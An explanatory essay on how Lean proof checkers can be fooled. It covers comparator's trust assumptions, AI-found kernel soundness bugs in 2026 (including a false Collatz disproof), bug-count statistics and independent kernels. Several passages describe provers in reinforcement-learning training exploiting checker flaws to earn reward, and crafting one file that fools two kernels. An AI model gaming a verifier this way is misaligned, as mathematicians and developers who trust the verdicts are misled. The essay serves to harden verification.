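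Other developers have begun to rely on comparator. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a benchmark that counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a homework-grading program that now uses comparator to confirm its verdicts.

### What comparator still trusts

Comparator's guarantee depends on several conditions listed on Reservoir. At least one of the kernels used must be correct, and the challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. Most users download a precompiled copy of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and someone who tampered with that copy could change what the definitions mean.

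The user must also never have compiled the solution on the same computer before running comparator, because hostile code in the solution could have altered the challenge. This condition is easy to break, because a mathematician who receives a proof will naturally open it in an editor, and the editor will run its code.

The sandbox is a separate program called landrun that relies on the operating system. Comparator's instructions add a restriction to guard against a known weakness in landrun. According to them, Linux 7.1 should fix the weakness. An attacker who escaped from the sandbox could change the challenge file or comparator itself without a bug in the proof checker's kernel. A user can avoid relying on the sandbox by compiling the solution on a different computer and copying over only the result.

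Users of Lean Eval have to install comparator, landrun and the exporter themselves, and anyone who replaced comparator with a doctored copy could make it accept anything. Reservoir's instructions for the benchmark pin all three programs to exact source versions. This prevents later changes from being included unnoticed, but users still have to trust the chosen versions and the compilers that build them.

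These conditions are much narrower than trusting all of Lean's software, and people can meet most of them with a clean computer and some discipline. This takes modest effort for a single important theorem but is harder when training a model.

### The cost of a strict check during training

Comparator took about 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent Erdős proof, because it rechecked all of Mathlib with the kernel. Böving considered that fine for a final check but guessed that AI training would need checks of a second or less. Jannis Limperg explained in the same discussion that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a training run waits for proofs to be checked.

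At each step of DeepSeek's training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs in total. At 20 seconds each, checking them all would take about 45 hours on one core, or just under three minutes on a thousand cores. Only the proofs that compile need the full check, so the actual time would be shorter. An AI company could run these checks, but it would be tempted to skip them.

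A faster tool could treat the theorems in a trusted library as axioms instead of rechecking their proofs. Rute thought developers needed a tool like this, because without a fast check their models would learn to exploit flaws in the front end and nobody would notice. Böving didn't want a fast mode in comparator itself, because people would no longer know what passing comparator meant. Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

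This division of labour seems right, but it exposes the weaker tool to the most search pressure. A strict check at the end can keep false proofs out of the published results, but it comes too late to keep them out of training.

### Whether the exposed surface shrinks or grows back

Comparator, when run properly, greatly reduces the attack surface. Lean's developers can add tactics, notation and parallel processing to the front end without giving a submission new ways to fool the final check, because comparator does not rely on the messages the front end prints. A new Lean feature can still create a hole in that check if it changes the kernel, the exporter, the export format or how Lean reads the challenge.

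Each release of the software around the kernel adds new code that an attacker might exploit. Parallel processing caused the faulty axiom report of 2025. According to Lean's manual, the command for printing axioms didn't work in files that used the newer module system, so users had to run it from a second file. Old weaknesses also remain in installations that haven't been updated. Bodla and Yang's fake proofs were accepted in August 2026, more than a year after the forum had explained the trick, because their software ran a Lean version from before the repair and its check for `sorry` missed it.

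The manual may encourage weaker checks. It warns about unreviewed AI proofs but says comparator should be necessary only in high-risk settings, such as competitions with large rewards. Training a prover by reinforcement learning is surely also high-risk, since the model is rewarded for every proof that passes.

In October 2025, Comparator rejected any solution that changed a definition used in the theorem, so it couldn't handle problems that ask the solver to supply a definition. It now accepts such problems, but according to Reservoir, solvers can game many of them. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and requires a proof that the solver's answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. A solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator will accept this, so a person still has to read the answer.

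## Whether kernel bugs run out as search grows

Both sides accept that Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs, but they disagree about how many are left. If the kernel had only a handful and developers have fixed most of them, further search will soon stop finding any. If each stronger model finds bugs that the last one missed, a month without new bugs is only weak evidence that the next month will have none.

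### The pace when people did the searching

Soundness bugs turned up slowly before people used AI models to look for them. According to Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, people found about one a year in Rocq, a widely used proof assistant formerly called Coq, and far fewer in Isabelle.

Paulson (2026) thinks the difference comes from design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he complains that only systems that store proof objects, like Rocq and Lean, seem to need to put everything into the kernel. Isabelle builds features such as inductive types out of simpler definitions, outside its kernel, so a mistake there can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. But people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and Paulson writes that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow."

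These rates measure how often bugs were discovered, though, so a low rate can mean few bugs or few people looking. Hardly anyone had a reason to attack a proof assistant. Honest users found a soundness bug only if their own work triggered it, and most of the bugs below need input that nobody would write by accident.

### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers. The search took about 72 hours, with tips from experts. The model found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a Lean kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

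At the earlier rate, people would have needed about seven years to find as many bugs in Rocq. A public model found in days what the people working on Rocq had missed. No bugs were found in Lean's kernel, but these numbers can't rank the kernels because the experts' tips were unequal across the systems. A model told where a checker is likely to be weak has a much easier job than one that has to read the code without guidance.

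### Eight soundness bugs in a month

Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August 2026, seven in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it. The table lists them with the year's other cases.

| Date (2026) | System | Finder | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lean: malformed number | James Hanson | SafeVerify rejected the example within six hours |
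| March | Rocq (7), nanoda (2), lean4lean (1) | Stérin with Claude Opus 4.6, about 72 hours | – |
| July | Lean kernel (1) | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Released 22 July |
| July | Lean kernel (1) | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance; Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug | One hour after the report of 28 July |
| Late July | Lean kernel (3, and possibly a fourth) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with a cybersecurity AI | Fixed by 1 August, released 10 August |
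| August | Lean kernel (2), runtime (1) | Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Released 21 August |
| September | Lean's string library | Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6 | Within five days |

This count depends on what qualifies as a soundness bug. Hanson wrote that he didn't know whether his January example was one, because it deliberately sent the kernel malformed data. Three of the late-July entries are included only because the developers called them "soundness bugs" in the release notes, which don't describe a proof of `False` for each.

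According to the Lean Language Reference, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from one of the August bugs, so counting exploits instead of bugs would give another total.

The July bug behind Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is also listed in the public catalogue of security flaws, as CVE-2026-72844. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. Jonathan Brossard, who had asked for a catalogue entry, scored it at 7.1 on an older version of the scale. In his advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), he wrongly wrote that no stable release contained the fix, which had come out in Lean 4.32.2 five days earlier. According to VulnCheck, the test version 4.33.0-rc1 still had the bug, so its higher version number could mislead users.

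Kumar published his exploit on 25 July, three days before Gopinathan reported the bug behind it, so anyone could have copied it in that time. Brossard noted that the Lean project hadn't enabled private vulnerability reporting on GitHub.

The table ends in September, but that isn't evidence that the bugs stopped then. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026) lists three more full releases up to 16 November (4.34.1, 4.35.0 and 4.36.0), followed two days later by the test version 4.37.0-rc1. In October, de Moura still described AI agents as "very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including the kernel, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). He linked to a second postmortem, dated 24 August, on what he called a kernel soundness bug hunt.

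### Which checks were missing

Triggering any of the eight Lean bugs required a program written to build a strange declaration and pass it straight to the kernel, since ordinary source text wouldn't produce one.

| First fixed in | What the software failed to check | Did it affect comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | That the value of an "opaque" definition has no leftover variables | No |
| 4.32.2 | The types of some parameters of nested inductive types | Yes |
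| 4.33.0 | Whether a type's level could turn out to be the level of propositions | Yes |
| 4.33.0 | Whether a submitted name clashes with names the kernel makes up | No |
| 4.33.0 | Something in the module system | No |
| 4.33.1 | That comparing two terms gives the same answer whatever came before | Probably |
| 4.33.1 | That a term's type is settled before ruling that the term is no proposition | Probably |
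| 4.33.1 | Whether a count of references has overflowed (in the runtime) | Probably |

The possible fourth bug in 4.33.0 was another gap in the checks for leftover variables, and it didn't affect comparator.

Comparator is immune to some of these bugs because it exports the submission as plain data and has a fresh kernel check that data. The 4.32.1 bug worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference notes that such code already had "other, blunter, ways" to pass off bad proofs. Two of the other bugs did get past Comparator. The Lean Language Reference explains that such bugs "survive the export format", so the bad declaration reaches the fresh kernel intact. Users were protected only if they also ran another checker, such as nanoda.

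The release notes for the August bugs don't mention comparator, but they warn that all three bugs matter when people check proofs from an untrusted source. They also report how nanoda, which reads exported proofs, handled the exploits for the first two. Those two exploits therefore seem to have stayed intact through export too, and comparator would probably have accepted them if it had used only Lean's official kernel.

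Two of the bugs involve Lean's special treatment of propositions. Lean counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must stop people from extracting data, such as a number, from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another proof of the same proposition could contain 1, and because the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. To apply this safeguard, the kernel has to determine whether something is a proposition. In one of the August bugs, it defaulted to "no" when it couldn't determine this, and so skipped the safeguard.

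The bug with levels was similar. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, with propositions at the bottom. A user may write a level as an expression with variables, and some of these expressions equal the bottom level only for certain values of the variables. The kernel failed to detect some of these expressions.

The comparison bug is stranger because none of the kernel's individual answers was false. Lean's procedure for deciding whether two terms are equal by definition is sound but incomplete, so a "yes" is always right, but a "no" may only mean that the procedure failed to establish equality. It could therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities, it also returned "yes" for the third. That answer was correct, but it had changed from "no"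 partway through the kernel's work. The kernel relies on these answers staying fixed when it generates the function for reasoning about an inductive type by induction. A crafted input used the change to make the function's type disagree with its computation rule, which led to a proof of `False`.

The developers' August repair made the answers independent of order, but the procedure still missed some equalities. In early December, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon that Lean's latest nightly build seemed to have an algorithm without this gap, adding "I think!". If so, the developers have removed the condition that made this bug possible and have also replaced part of the code that every type check depends on.

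The runtime bug was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, and an attacker could make it overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using. Because the bug was outside the kernel, even a line-by-line review of the kernel's code could miss it.

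### Whether the bugs lay only in added layers

In his March essay, de Moura argued that soundness bugs occurred only in extension layers, the features developers add to a kernel's basic type theory. If that were true, users could trust the core and worry only about the extensions.

Several of the later bugs fit the March claim because they were in additions to the core type theory. The kernel translates nested inductive types into ordinary ones, and both the unchecked parameters and the name clash arose in that translation. The module system is also an addition. But at least two of the eight bugs were in the core, since levels and the test for propositions belong to the basic type theory. Two others could arguably be placed in either group. One involved the check for leftover variables in opaque definitions. That check is among the first a Lean kernel runs on any declaration, although opaque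 definitions could count as an extra feature. The other was in a cache, which is an optimisation, but of a comparison central to type checking. The March claim fairly described the bugs known at the time, but within five months it no longer did.

De Moura's postmortem of 1 August makes a narrower claim, that the Collatz bug was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory." The record supports this for all eight bugs. Each was a programming mistake, and none suggests that Lean's logic is inconsistent. That is good news, but it doesn't help anyone who was training a model against the faulty program at the time.

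His expectations also seem to have changed by then. According to Brossard, he said of the July bug that this was "going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting such errors.

### What a clean record can and cannot bound

One might reply that people have checked enormous numbers of Lean proofs over the years, and that kernel bugs have hardly ever mattered. This is good evidence about accidents. Suppose each honest proof has the same small chance ε of passing only because of a kernel bug, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no such case in n proofs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the largest ε that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this to 5%:

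```
(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05
ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

With 300,000 honest proofs and no failures, ε is at most about one in 100,000. According to de Moura, con-leche, a newer Lean kernel with a machine-checked proof of consistency, has checked all of Mathlib, which supports a record of this kind.

But the bound applies only to proofs drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker doesn't draw proofs that way. The Collatz bug is an extreme case. Lean's front end checks the parameters that the kernel failed to check and rejects bad ones, so ordinary Lean source could never trigger the bug. After a trillion proofs from ordinary source had passed, the formula would have put ε below three in a trillion, but an attacker who knew about the bug could still have proved `False` on the first attempt.

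People can doubt the kernel and still have good reason to believe a colleague's proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, around 45% of which came with Lean code. It rejects both the assumption that the papers with Lean code must be correct and the view that the code is little evidence of correctness because Lean had a soundness bug and "could well have more". It recommends extra tests for AI-written code. Lean probably does have more bugs, but they matter far more for code from a system rewarded for passing the checker than for code a mathematician wrote by hand.

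Failed attacks also give a bound, but it applies only to the model used. Suppose developers run the same model against the kernel 30 times, for a week each, and it never succeeds. By the same formula, the chance that another such week succeeds is at most about 10%, provided the runs are independent. If the model ignores the same part of the code every time, the 30 runs provide little more evidence than one.

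Stérin's result shows how much that last point matters. VulnCheck lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug, so the bug was already there in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in the official kernel. Finding nothing therefore didn't mean the kernel was free of bugs, though it may have accurately reflected what that model could do with those tips.

### A stock being emptied or a yield that rises

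The burst of kernel bugs found in July and August has two possible explanations. The first is that Lean's kernel held a limited number of old mistakes that nobody had seriously tried to exploit, and strong models found most of them in a few weeks when they went through the code for the first time. If so, the burst should soon tail off.

Some of the evidence fits the view that kernel bugs run out. The unchecked parameters, the name clash and the cache exploits all involve inductive types, and bugs that cluster in one part of a program are easier to clear out. Arthur Adjedj is now renovating the kernel and is also working on simpler kernels. The August hardening may also stop bugs that nobody has found yet, since a mistake in the functions that the kernel generates for inductive types may now cause an error message instead of a proof of `False`.

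On the second reading, the number of bugs found depends mostly on which model is searching. Claude Opus 4.6 found none in the official kernel in March. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find one in July, and OpenAI's specialised and internal models then found six more. Also in July, people reported unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and in nanoda within about a week of each other. According to de Moura, Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested that this happened because models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available. In Firefox, too, the stronger model found many more bugs.

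That sequence isn't a fair test of the models. The searchers had different tips, tools and probably budgets. The Collatz bug also made news, so more people started looking just as the models improved. If Stérin had given Claude Opus 4.6 better tips about Lean, or ten times as long, it might have found some of the bugs in March.

The two readings also conflict less than they appear to. A kernel might have 20 bugs, of which one model can find the four easiest, a second can find ten, and a third can find all 20. If developers fix the bugs each model finds before the next one searches, the models find 4, 6 and then 10 new bugs. The count rises with each model even though the last one leaves no bugs. Another kernel might have 200 bugs, of which the same three models can find 4, 10 and 20. The counts of new bugs are again 4, 6 and 10, but 180 bugs remain. Someone who has only the counts can't tell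 the two kernels apart.

Kernel bugs are finite, as Thomas and Bobby Holley emphasise, but that doesn't settle much. The number of bugs just beyond the reach of today's models matters more. The record suggests that many remain, mainly because the Collatz bug survived every earlier search, including an AI search that found ten proofs of `False` in other kernels. The discovery of eight bugs in a month also suggests that they are not close to running out.

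Defenders may not need to find every bug, only those a given attacker could find, as long as they fix them before the attacker finds them. This worked in August, when OpenAI's internal models found three bugs and Lean's developers released the fixes. If the strongest models always search the kernel before anyone trains a weaker prover against it, there may be no bugs left that the weaker prover can find. The plan is weakest when a company is training a model more capable than any before it, because no equally capable model has yet searched the kernel. The training run may itself be the first search at that level.

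New code also keeps adding bugs. De Moura writes that Breitner is reviewing Adjedj's renovation of the kernel to make sure that it introduces no new holes. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, one recent proof repository has more than 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. To cope with this scale, De Moura wants new binary export formats and incremental checking, both of which would add code to the path between a submitted proof and its verdict.

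### Data that would decide between them

Stérin's is the only search in the table with a figure for effort. Lean's release notes list the finders and often the models, but not the hours, costs or number of failed runs. Finding eight bugs with a thousand dollars of computing would suggest that many more are easy to find, while needing ten million dollars to find the same eight would suggest that the last few had already been hard to find.

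Searchers could start by publishing their failed searches as well as the bugs they find. For each search, they would need to report the model, the computing budget, the kernel version and any expert tips. If the computing needed to find each new bug rises steeply while the model stays the same, that model is running out of bugs it can find. If it falls again whenever a better model arrives, the second reading is right for the time being.

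Overlap between searches is informative too. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for bugs, provided two teams search the same version of the kernel without sharing results. If they find n₁ and n₂ bugs, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

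Suppose one team finds eight bugs and the other finds six. If four are in common, the estimated total is 12, and the teams have already found ten of them. If only one is in common, the estimate is 48, and most of the bugs are still there. The estimate tends to be too low because two models are likely to find the same easy bugs, and because it leaves out any bug that neither could ever find.

A more direct experiment would use the kernel as it stood in March 2026. Researchers could give Claude Opus 4.6 and several newer models the same tips and the same budget, and count how many of the bugs known today each model finds. If Claude Opus 4.6 found most of them, the summer's burst came mainly from greater effort, whereas if only the newer models did, it came from greater ability. The researchers would have to use models trained before the bugs became public, or cut the models off from the internet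 and test them for memorized bugs, because a model could otherwise repeat bugs from the release notes instead of finding them.

Developers could also plant new bugs in a copy of the current kernel to measure how good a searcher is. Say a model finds each planted bug with probability q, and finds no real ones. If k real bugs of similar difficulty remained, the chance of missing them all would be

(1 − q)ᵏ.

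With q at 90%, the model would miss a single remaining bug one time in ten, and two remaining bugs one time in a hundred. With q at 20%, it would miss both bugs 64% of the time, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence that no bugs remain. These figures assume that the remaining bugs are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Planted bugs may be easier to find than an oversight that experienced programmers have missed for years, and nobody knows how to plant a bug as hard to find as the ones that every search so far has missed.

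## Whether several independent kernels are much harder to fool than one

Users who can't be sure that one kernel is free of bugs can run the same exported proof through two. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of files that exploit each kernel, a submitter then needs a file in the overlap E₁ ∩ E₂ to fool both. Adding another kernel can't enlarge the overlap, so even a poor kernel can't make the procedure less sound, as long as users require every kernel to accept the proof.

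In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Thomas hopes that the Lean community will write so many different kernels that even a much stronger AI could not feasibly fool them all at once. He mentions this as one way Lean's defenders might win.

### When the odds multiply and when the costs add

Suppose a share ε₁ of all attempts fools the first kernel and a share ε₂ fools the second. If the failures are independent, the share that fools both is

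ε₁ · ε₂.

If one in a million attempts fools each kernel, and the two kernels fail independently, then one in a trillion attempts fools both. A billion attempts would almost certainly fool either kernel alone, but there is only a 0.1% chance that any one of them would fool both.

This calculation assumes that one file has to trigger both bugs by chance. Lean's kernels are public, so a searcher can run them separately, find a bug in each, and then try to build one file that uses both. That takes roughly 1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ attempts, plus the work of combining the bugs. In the example, finding the two bugs separately takes about two million attempts, while triggering both by chance would take about a trillion.

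Combining two bugs isn't always possible. If a file simply contains one exploit for each kernel, each kernel will reject the part meant for the other. But some bugs make a kernel skip part of a file. The other kernel's exploit can then go in the skipped part, which only that kernel will check.

If the kernels have N₁ and N₂ bugs, s of them shared, and any two different bugs can be combined with probability f, the expected number of ways to fool both is roughly

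s + f · N₁ · N₂.

With five bugs in each kernel, none shared, and f at 10%, that comes to 2.5. If developers cut each kernel to two bugs, it falls to 0.4. Hardening therefore helps more when people use two kernels, because the number of possible pairs of bugs falls from 25 to 4 while the number of bugs in each kernel falls only from five to two.

A second kernel should help more during training than against a deliberate attacker. If a model gets a reward only when both kernels accept, an attempt that happens to fool only one kernel gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. This protection weakens once the model can plan a single attempt that attacks both kernels.

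### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, one file fooled two kernels through two unrelated bugs. The file contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The problem has attracted "serious mathematicians and cranks alike", as Paulson puts it, for nearly a century.

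On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a repository containing an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" in the launch of his company, which relies on Candle, a different proof checker that he co-wrote.

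skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, quotes much of de Moura's explanation. The official kernel's bug involved nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, someone might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, so that "tree" appears inside "list". The kernel handles this by creating an auxiliary type to stand for "list of trees" and checking that instead. But the outer type can have a parameter that none of its fields mention. Such a parameter doesn't appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it, and even a meaningless expression could pass.

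Nanoda did check that parameter. In Kumar's file, the parameter contained a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structured value. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, but the old nanoda didn't verify that name, so it accepted a projection applied to a value of an unrelated type. The file needed both bugs to pass both kernels, because the official kernel could have rejected this expression if it had examined it, and nanoda had no gap in its handling of nested types.

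On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. About an hour later, Lean's developers pushed a fix, which Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

Nobody knows whether the AI model found the nanoda bug itself. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it needed to find only one new bug, and the main lesson is that an outdated second kernel offers little protection. If it found both bugs itself, it carried out the whole two-step search that the multiplication leaves out.

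De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users need current versions of both. He is right about Kumar's file, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it on the day it appeared. But in mid-July, before nanoda was repaired, the newest versions of both kernels still had their bugs, so the same file could have fooled people who had installed every update. Updating removes only reported bugs, and an attacker may have found a pair that is still unreported.

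Outdated copies of nanoda are also likely. Comparator's users have to compile nanoda themselves if they want it, according to Reservoir. After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers strongly recommended that anyone checking potentially malicious proofs upgrade nanoda as well, and promised to invest in more independent kernels.

Adding lean4lean wouldn't have helped, because it had the same gap as the official kernel. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share some bugs and that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation".

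### What nanoda caught and what it missed

The three bugs that Daniel Selsam found in August with OpenAI's internal models affected nanoda differently, according to the Lean Language Reference.

Nanoda, which was written separately, had the same bug in its test for propositions and also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean didn't have the bug, even though it is a port of Lean's kernel. Shared ancestry makes shared bugs more likely, but it doesn't reliably predict which bugs kernels will share.

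Nanoda caught both exploits of the comparison bug, in which the official kernel's answers depended on earlier comparisons. This case also shows why a second kernel is better than a second run of the first. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, affected versions of the official kernel rebuilt the same faulty induction function when they replayed the exported file, and accepted it again. Kernels that constructed the function independently rejected the file. Checking with several official releases wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since according to the Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, one of the exploits worked on versions 4.28.0 to 4.33.0.

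The overflow in reference counts couldn't affect nanoda, which is written in Rust and doesn't use Lean's runtime. Lean4lean does use that runtime, so it may have been exposed. Writing a kernel in another language protects against this kind of bug, but it didn't protect against the bug in the test for propositions.

Including the Collatz bug and the one involving levels, five of the summer's bugs could get past comparator, or probably could, if it used only the official kernel. Lean's 4.33.0 notes indicate that nanoda would have protected users from the levels bug. A current nanoda would therefore have stopped exploits of four of the five, unless the attacker combined them with a separate nanoda bug.

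Five cases are too few to estimate precisely what proportion of the official kernel's bugs nanoda shares. Assuming that proportion is fixed, one shared bug in five gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. The proportion also matters less to a determined attacker, who would ignore the four bugs that nanoda catches and use the fifth.

The evidence from nanoda's bugs is slightly more encouraging. Stérin's March search found two proofs of `False` in nanoda and none in the official kernel, and only nanoda had the faulty projection check. These three bugs bring the known total across the two kernels to eight, counting the runtime, and the kernels shared one of them. However, the official kernel had a weakness related to nanoda's faulty projection check. Soon after the Collatz episode, Lean's developers made the official kernel check the type name when it compares two projections. They classed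 this change as hardening and did not say that anyone could have exploited the old behaviour.

### Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this question long before Lean existed, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. This approach relied on the versions failing independently, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

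Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that would use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

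The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Most of these inputs caused only two or three programs to fail, but two inputs caused eight to fail.

By their counts, two programs picked at random from the 27 both failed on an average of about 13 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. A second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, whereas independence would have reduced them by a factor of nearly 2,000.

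People don't need to copy from each other for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. One program then fails with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The last term, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in a thousand makes half of all programs fail, and the others make none fail. One program then fails 0.05% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.025% of the time, so adding the second only halves the failure rate. Squaring the single-program rate would give 0.000025%.

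For the earlier kernel with ε at one in a billion, a billion blind attempts have a 63% chance of finding an exploit. If a second kernel let through one in fifty of these exploits, as in the 1986 experiment, the chance of fooling both would be about 2%. That is a large improvement, but if the two kernels were equally good and failed independently, the chance would be about one in a billion. These estimates don't cover directed search, because Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random.

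### Thirty-six kernels and 97 invalid proofs

Lean now has enough kernels for a rough version of the same experiment. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs different kernels on the same exported proofs (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). It had five checkers in late February and seven in March. By late November it listed 36 entries, in languages that include Haskell, Fortran, COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly.

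There are fewer independent kernels than entries. At least eight entries appear from their names to be variants of others. For example, tenet exists in C#, Haskell and Java. Some kernels also start from another's code. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda that saves time by not comparing the types of proofs in some cases.

The site includes 97 invalid proofs that every kernel should reject. In the late-November results, 27 of the 36 entries accepted none of them, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The other nine accepted between one and six each, totaling 29 wrong acceptances across 14 tests. In seven of those tests, more than one entry accepted the invalid proof. The descriptions below are based on the tests' names.

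| Test | Subject | Entries that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` | Treatment of proofs in the computation rules of nested types | 6 |
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel` | The same, for ordinary inductive types | 3 |
| `nested-name-capture` | Name clashes involving nested types | 3 |
| `nested-rec-hijack` | A substituted induction function for a nested type | 3 |
| `nested-rec-rule-nfields` | A wrong number of fields in a nested type's computation rule | 3 |
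| `const-level-arity` | A constant with the wrong number of levels | 2 |
| `inductive-undeclared-universe` | An inductive type that uses an undeclared level | 2 |

The errors cluster in nested inductive types, where the official kernel had the Collatz bug and a bug with name clashes. Five of the 97 tests have "nested" in their names, and they account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances. One of the five tests for the Collatz bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that, in August, an old official release and the entry `parse-only` accepted it, while the current kernels that ran the test to the end rejected it. In November a newer entry, metalean-fast, accepted it, even though the test and the explanation had been public for months.

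Thomas attributes this cluster to two things: nested types are among the last parts of Lean left to formalize for lean4lean, and type theorists are still studying inductive types. Nested types are the kernel's equivalent of an input that many programmers get wrong.

The nine entries shared far more mistakes than they would have if their errors were independent. Across all pairs of entries, excluding pairs that are variants of the same kernel, there were 23 shared mistakes. If each entry had made its mistakes on tests picked at random from the 97, the expected total would be about three. This comparison is better evidence about unfinished kernels than about the best ones, because several of the nine are incomplete and many tests target places where some kernel has already failed.

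The perfect scores are also weak evidence about how the kernels would handle the next exploit. Developers often add a test because someone has found a bug, and then repair their kernels until the test passes. Passing all 97 tests therefore shows only that a kernel has no bug that these tests can trigger. Running each new exploit on every kernel as it stood the day before the discovery would be more informative. Over a year or two, this would show how often an exploit aimed at the official kernel also fools nanoda, with a larger sample than the current five.

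Developers' descriptions of their own kernels are even weaker evidence. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls that kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepted two of the invalid proofs.

### Kernels that take their rules from each other

Anyone who writes an independent kernel also needs to know what it should accept. In February, Breitner wrote that the specification for external checkers wasn't clear, and asked whether it was just the official kernel, with all its strange corner cases.

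A small disagreement in January shows how checker authors settle such questions. Nanoda accepted declarations labeled as theorems that didn't state a proposition. James Hanson asked whether this affected soundness. Breitner replied that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but that checkers should probably agree because there was little to rely on besides the official kernel. Chris Bailey then added the missing check to nanoda.

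In that case nanoda only became stricter, so the change was harmless. But an author who resolves every doubtful case by matching the official kernel's behavior will also reproduce its mistakes, even without reusing any of its code. Knight and Leveson's students at least had a written specification. If one AI model helps write several kernels, it may repeat the same mistakes in each, even if they are in different languages.

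Some differences remain. The Arena has 30 tests for corner cases with no required answer, where developers know of no threat to soundness. In November, the official kernel and nanoda gave opposite answers on five of them, and the official kernel and lean4lean did so on three. Such disagreements give developers good places to look for bugs, which they would lose if every kernel were made to match the official one.

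### Which second kernel to add

Running another kernel takes little compute. On the Arena's largest test, which contains all of Mathlib, nanoda uses about half as much processor time as the official kernel, and the fastest entry uses about a thirtieth as much.

False rejections are a bigger problem. Lean4lean rejected seven of the 150 valid tests in November, including a 1.5-gigabyte one called `navier-stokes-euler`. Nanoda rejected none, although it declined two. If users required all 36 entries to accept a proof, they would spend much of their time investigating rejections of valid proofs, and would soon start to ignore them. Two or three reliable kernels that differ in the right places are more useful than all 36.

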